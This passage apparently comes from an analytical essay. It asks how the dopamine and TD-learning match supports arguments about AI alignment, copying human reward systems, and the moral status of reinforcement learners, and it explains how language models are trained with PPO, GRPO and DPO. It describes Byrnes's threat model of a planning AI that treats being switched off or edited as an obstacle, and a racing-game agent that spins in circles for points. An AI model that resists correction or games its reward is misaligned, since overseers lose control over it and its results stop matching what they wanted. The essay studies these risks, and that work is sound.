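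4. Nobody knows what to write so that such an AI would care whether people live or die.
5. With the wrong reward function, the AI would be callously indifferent to human welfare.

Byrnes supports the second premise with a comparison to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games by planning. If its reward were always zero, he writes, it would produce random moves forever and would never start fighting for justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise aggression and others that organise parenting, and he expects the same in humans. The MuZero comparison is good evidence that this kind of program needs a reward to acquire goals, but weaker evidence about people, whose brains may contain more than a learning algorithm and a reward. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists reject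 his claim that the cortex starts out knowing nothing useful. If they are right, some human concern for others might be partly built into the cortex. That would weaken his second premise but would not be very reassuring about AI, because a machine without those built-in parts would still lack the concern.

The fourth premise may seem odd because so much reinforcement learning works well. Byrnes attributes this success to a loop in which programmers train an agent, look at what it does, and change the reward if they don't like it. In the racing game Coast Runners, a boat collected points by spinning in circles, and the programmers could respond by rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course. He expects this loop to fail once an AI plans well enough to foresee that people might switch it off or edit it, because it would treat that as an obstacle. The danger is greatest for an AI with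 strong preferences about the distant future. He doesn't think every capable AI must have only such preferences, because people have a mixture of preferences and still built science and the world economy.

Byrnes has changed his mind about dopamine, which in effect tests how much of this depends on it. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021) he accepted that a large group of dopamine neurons seems to signal reward prediction errors, but suggested that no part of the brain does TD learning. In the model he proposed, the prediction came from a circuit that forecast only the reward about to arrive, much as in Rescorla and Wagner's rule. In January 2023 he added a warning that the essay had "important errors". In a comment below it he called this proposal very strange and said he couldn't remember why he had believed it.

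His revised series includes a mechanism much closer to TD learning. A predictor learns to anticipate an innate signal when one arrives, and otherwise learns to keep its output steady from one moment to the next, which is a form of bootstrapping. In 2021, when he rejected TD learning, he expected researchers to give powerful AI systems simple reward functions and cause a catastrophe, and he still warns of this after bringing something like TD learning back into his model.

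The argument therefore depends on the brain and the future AI running the same general kind of algorithm, one that learns from a separate reward function. It would still hold if TD learning were only approximately right about the brain, and probably also if the correct theory were instead ANCCR, in which the brain works back from rewards to cues.

Convergence bears instead on whether anyone will build such an AI. Byrnes starts by supposing that someone does. He expects it in 5 to 25 years but admits that it could take more or less time. If good learners tend to end up resembling brains, engineers might build one without copying anything, and his argument would apply to much more of future AI. There is little evidence for that kind of convergence. Engineers could also build one by imitating the brain, as they did when they took ideas about prediction errors from animal psychology.

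### Copying the brain's reward system

If the danger lies in the reward function, one response is to copy the one people have. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues surveyed ways neuroscience might make AI safer. One of their proposals is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities its learning procedures optimize.

Byrnes makes a related argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*: if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. He thinks that if people can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. He therefore treats innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for alignment, but regards the code that would produce good motives as an unsolved problem.

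One of the drives he studies is Approval Reward, which he connects with enforcing norms and seeking status. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that this drive explains several things people find natural, such as letting their goals change over the years. He also argues against optimists that if people behave decently because of one particular reward, their decency is no reason to expect the same from a machine that lacks it.

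The proposal to copy the reward system has three premises: that human decency comes largely from innate rewards, that scientists can identify those rewards, and that the rewards would have a similar effect in a machine.

Dopamine recordings are of limited help with the second premise, because they show prediction errors rather than the rewards a designer needs. A response of 0.25 could follow a reward of 0.25 that the animal didn't expect at all, or a reward of 1 when it expected 0.75. To work out the reward, a researcher has to know what the animal predicted, and that depends on which theory of dopamine is right. The social rewards are also hard to write down. Byrnes suggests trying to write the part of the reward function that leads to jealousy. The function can't use everyday concepts such as "rival", because it has to work with information that the hypothalamus and brainstem have.

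The brain may have more than one reward function. Byrnes points out that in songbirds, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area connect to the brain's singing system, and those are the ones that carry error signals about the song. He still thinks the brain may send separate rewards to separate circuits so that each learns faster from its own mistakes. If so, an AI with a single reward copied from the brain would lack part of what makes the brain work.

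The third premise relies on the match more than the others do, because a reward has its effect only through the rule that learns from it. Suppose that meeting a stranger brings approval (+1) or disapproval (−1) with equal probability, and that learners weight positive and negative errors unequally, as in distributional reinforcement learning. A learner then settles on a value of 2τ − 1 for meeting strangers, where τ is the weight on positive errors as a share of the total. A learner with τ = 0.25 values meeting strangers at −0.5, and one with τ = 0.75 values it at +0.5. If staying home is worth zero, the first would stay home and the second would go out, even though both have the same copied reward function.

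So if TD learning is only approximately right, this proposal could fail even with a perfect copy of the human reward function. Its supporters need to know the brain's algorithm in some detail, including how it weights good and bad surprises, and the dopamine theories disagree on those details. They would also be copying a system with known faults, since people with normal human drives can be cruel. Studying social drives could still be worthwhile, because even an imperfect clue about what to reward would help.

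### Whether learning programs matter morally

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, uses the match for a different purpose. He argues:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on the number and complexity of the operations in a mind that are relevant to its wellbeing.
2. Existing reinforcement-learning programs capture, in simplified form, important operations of animal minds.
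3. Those operations are quite relevant to wellbeing.
4. Such programs therefore deserve a very small but nonzero degree of moral consideration.

The second premise depends on the match. Tomasik writes that brief bursts of dopamine represent a signal "precisely analogous" to the TD error, and that researchers typically take the connection for granted. That was too strong, given the disputes that have followed. But his conclusion requires only that the program and the brain share a loosely defined operation. He even mentions that the brain might directly adjust its tendencies to act, without estimating values, in which case a program that learned that way would resemble it too. The argument doesn't depend on convergence, because a program that engineers had copied exactly from a rat's brain would have the same claim to moral concern as one they had invented.

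His third premise is harder to defend, because shared operations don't usually matter morally. As he points out, people and computers can both add. He answers that reinforcement learning gives an agent goals, and that the reward function defines how far it satisfies them. But he also thinks pleasure goes with the reward itself and not with the TD error that drives learning, because after training dopamine responds to the cue, while people get most of their pleasure from consuming the reward. The match concerns the TD error, so it is evidence about the part of the system that matters less morally on his own account.

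Agent B gets −1 for every smile. If something like suffering tracked the prediction error, it would shrink from −1 on the first trial to about −0.12 after 20, and B would have almost stopped suffering. If it tracked the reward, the twentieth smile would be as bad as the first. But the sign of the reward may not show whether an experience is good or bad. Byrnes calls it a paradox that adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference in reinforcement learning, while people feel strongly that experiences are good, bad or neutral. Adding 2 to all of B's rewards would make a smile worth +1 and its absence +2, and B would still avoid smiles. Its choices would not show whether it was escaping pain or picking the greater of two pleasures. The amount added can matter in other settings, for example when the learner is able to end the task early.

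The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If sentience comes in degrees and simple versions of its ingredients count for a little, then almost any learning program qualifies, whether or not it matches dopamine signals. Tomasik warns that trivial programs can pass simple tests of sentience without being sentient to any appreciable degree, and he recommends using many tests together. A TD learner takes only a few lines of code, so it seems to be one of these trivial programs. He adds that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should still give such programs some small probability of having experiences that matter. The match may raise that probability slightly, but it can't establish the initial probability.

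### How language models learn from reward

Most of these arguments now come up in discussions of language models, so it matters how those models learn. Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then use rewards to adjust its behaviour, and several of the methods for doing this have no component that corresponds to TD learning.

OpenAI used the version closest to the brain theories for InstructGPT in 2022. People compared answers, a reward model learned to predict their judgments, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. PPO normally also trains a value estimate, which forecasts the final score as the model writes its answer. If the forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.2 after a bad step in an argument, the error at that point is −0.3, even though the model hasn't received its score yet. This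 is a TD error. PPO usually blends several successive TD errors, as TD(λ) does.

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that drops the value estimate, and used it to train its reasoning model R1 the following year. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm scores them and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers to a maths problem are right. The average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. It then makes every word of the right answers more probable and every word of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to those numbers.

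GRPO still has something like a prediction error, because it compares each reward with the model's average reward on that question. If all eight answers are right, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them, just as a fully predicted reward leaves no error in Rescorla and Wagner's rule. But GRPO calculates the average afresh from each group of answers, so no part of the model has to learn to predict it. In the terms used earlier, GRPO is a Monte Carlo method. It has nothing corresponding to V(next), so the error can't move back from the reward to an earlier sign of it. If a wrong answer has one bad step, every word in the answer gets −0.58, including the good ones.

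Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without a separate reward model too. It takes pairs of answers and makes the one that people preferred more probable relative to the other. The companies with the strongest models disclose little about their current training, so it is hard to tell how common each method is. But the published methods are enough to show that a model can learn from reward, and learn well, without estimating values. (Such a model could still come to compute TD errors internally while it reads, as Demircan and colleagues reported for Llama 3. That would be a result of its training and not the rule that trained it.)

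For the alignment arguments, the missing value estimate probably matters less than the training on text. Byrnes thinks that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, in a form unlike anything in biology. A person who hears a sentence predicts sounds, but to say it she has to send commands to her mouth, and her predictions don't turn directly into those commands. In his account, she imitates others because past rewards have made her want to. A language model that has only learned to predict text outputs its predictions directly, with no reward involved. This contrast will weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement.

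Byrnes also points out that the connections in a person's brain change while she works on a problem, whereas the language models he was describing in 2023 kept theirs fixed as they reasoned. A developer could therefore test the same model repeatedly, which is one of the advantages Belrose and Pope claim. Byrnes wanted them to say clearly that their essay wouldn't apply to an AI that keeps learning as it works. This is a reasonable request, but his own argument needs a similar caveat, because it is about learners that resemble brains, and today's language models provide only indirect evidence about them.

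Each hopeful argument weakens at least a little when applied to language models. Shard theory's first premise is about people, and its second is less secure if a model learns most of its tendencies from text before it gets any reward. Learning from text might even help, because human writing is full of human values, but then imitation would be the reason for hope. Belrose and Pope's argument hardly changes, since it relies mainly on developers' control over training. Tomasik's second premise is a little weaker for a model trained without a value estimate, though he allows for other forms of reinforcement learning.

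The table sets out what each argument needs from the dopamine match and how well the evidence supports it.

| Argument | Claim it needs | Support for that claim | If TD learning is only approximately right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory: similar training could produce similar values | The same algorithm, loosely: reward strengthens what led to it in brains and in AI | Good for simple learning in animals, weak for adult human values | Survives in outline, with less reliable predictions |
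| Belrose and Pope: an AI is easier to shape than a child | Less than a correlation with TD errors: rewards can shape what a learner cares about | Good that rewards change behaviour, disputed as an explanation of human kindness | Survives almost unchanged |
| Byrnes: brain-like AI is dangerous without the right reward function | The same general kind of algorithm, with a separate reward function | Fairly good that the brain learns from reward, disputed that reward is the source of all desires | Survives, as it did when he rejected TD learning |
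| Engineers will arrive at brain-like AI without copying the brain | Convergence | Weak | Becomes weaker |
| Copying the brain's reward system would give an AI human-like motives | The same algorithm in detail | Weak, because the details are in dispute | Could fail even with a perfect copy |
| Tomasik: simple learning programs matter slightly | A similar operation in brains and programs | Fairly good for prediction errors, disputed for full TD errors | Survives, because it depends mainly on his view of sentience |
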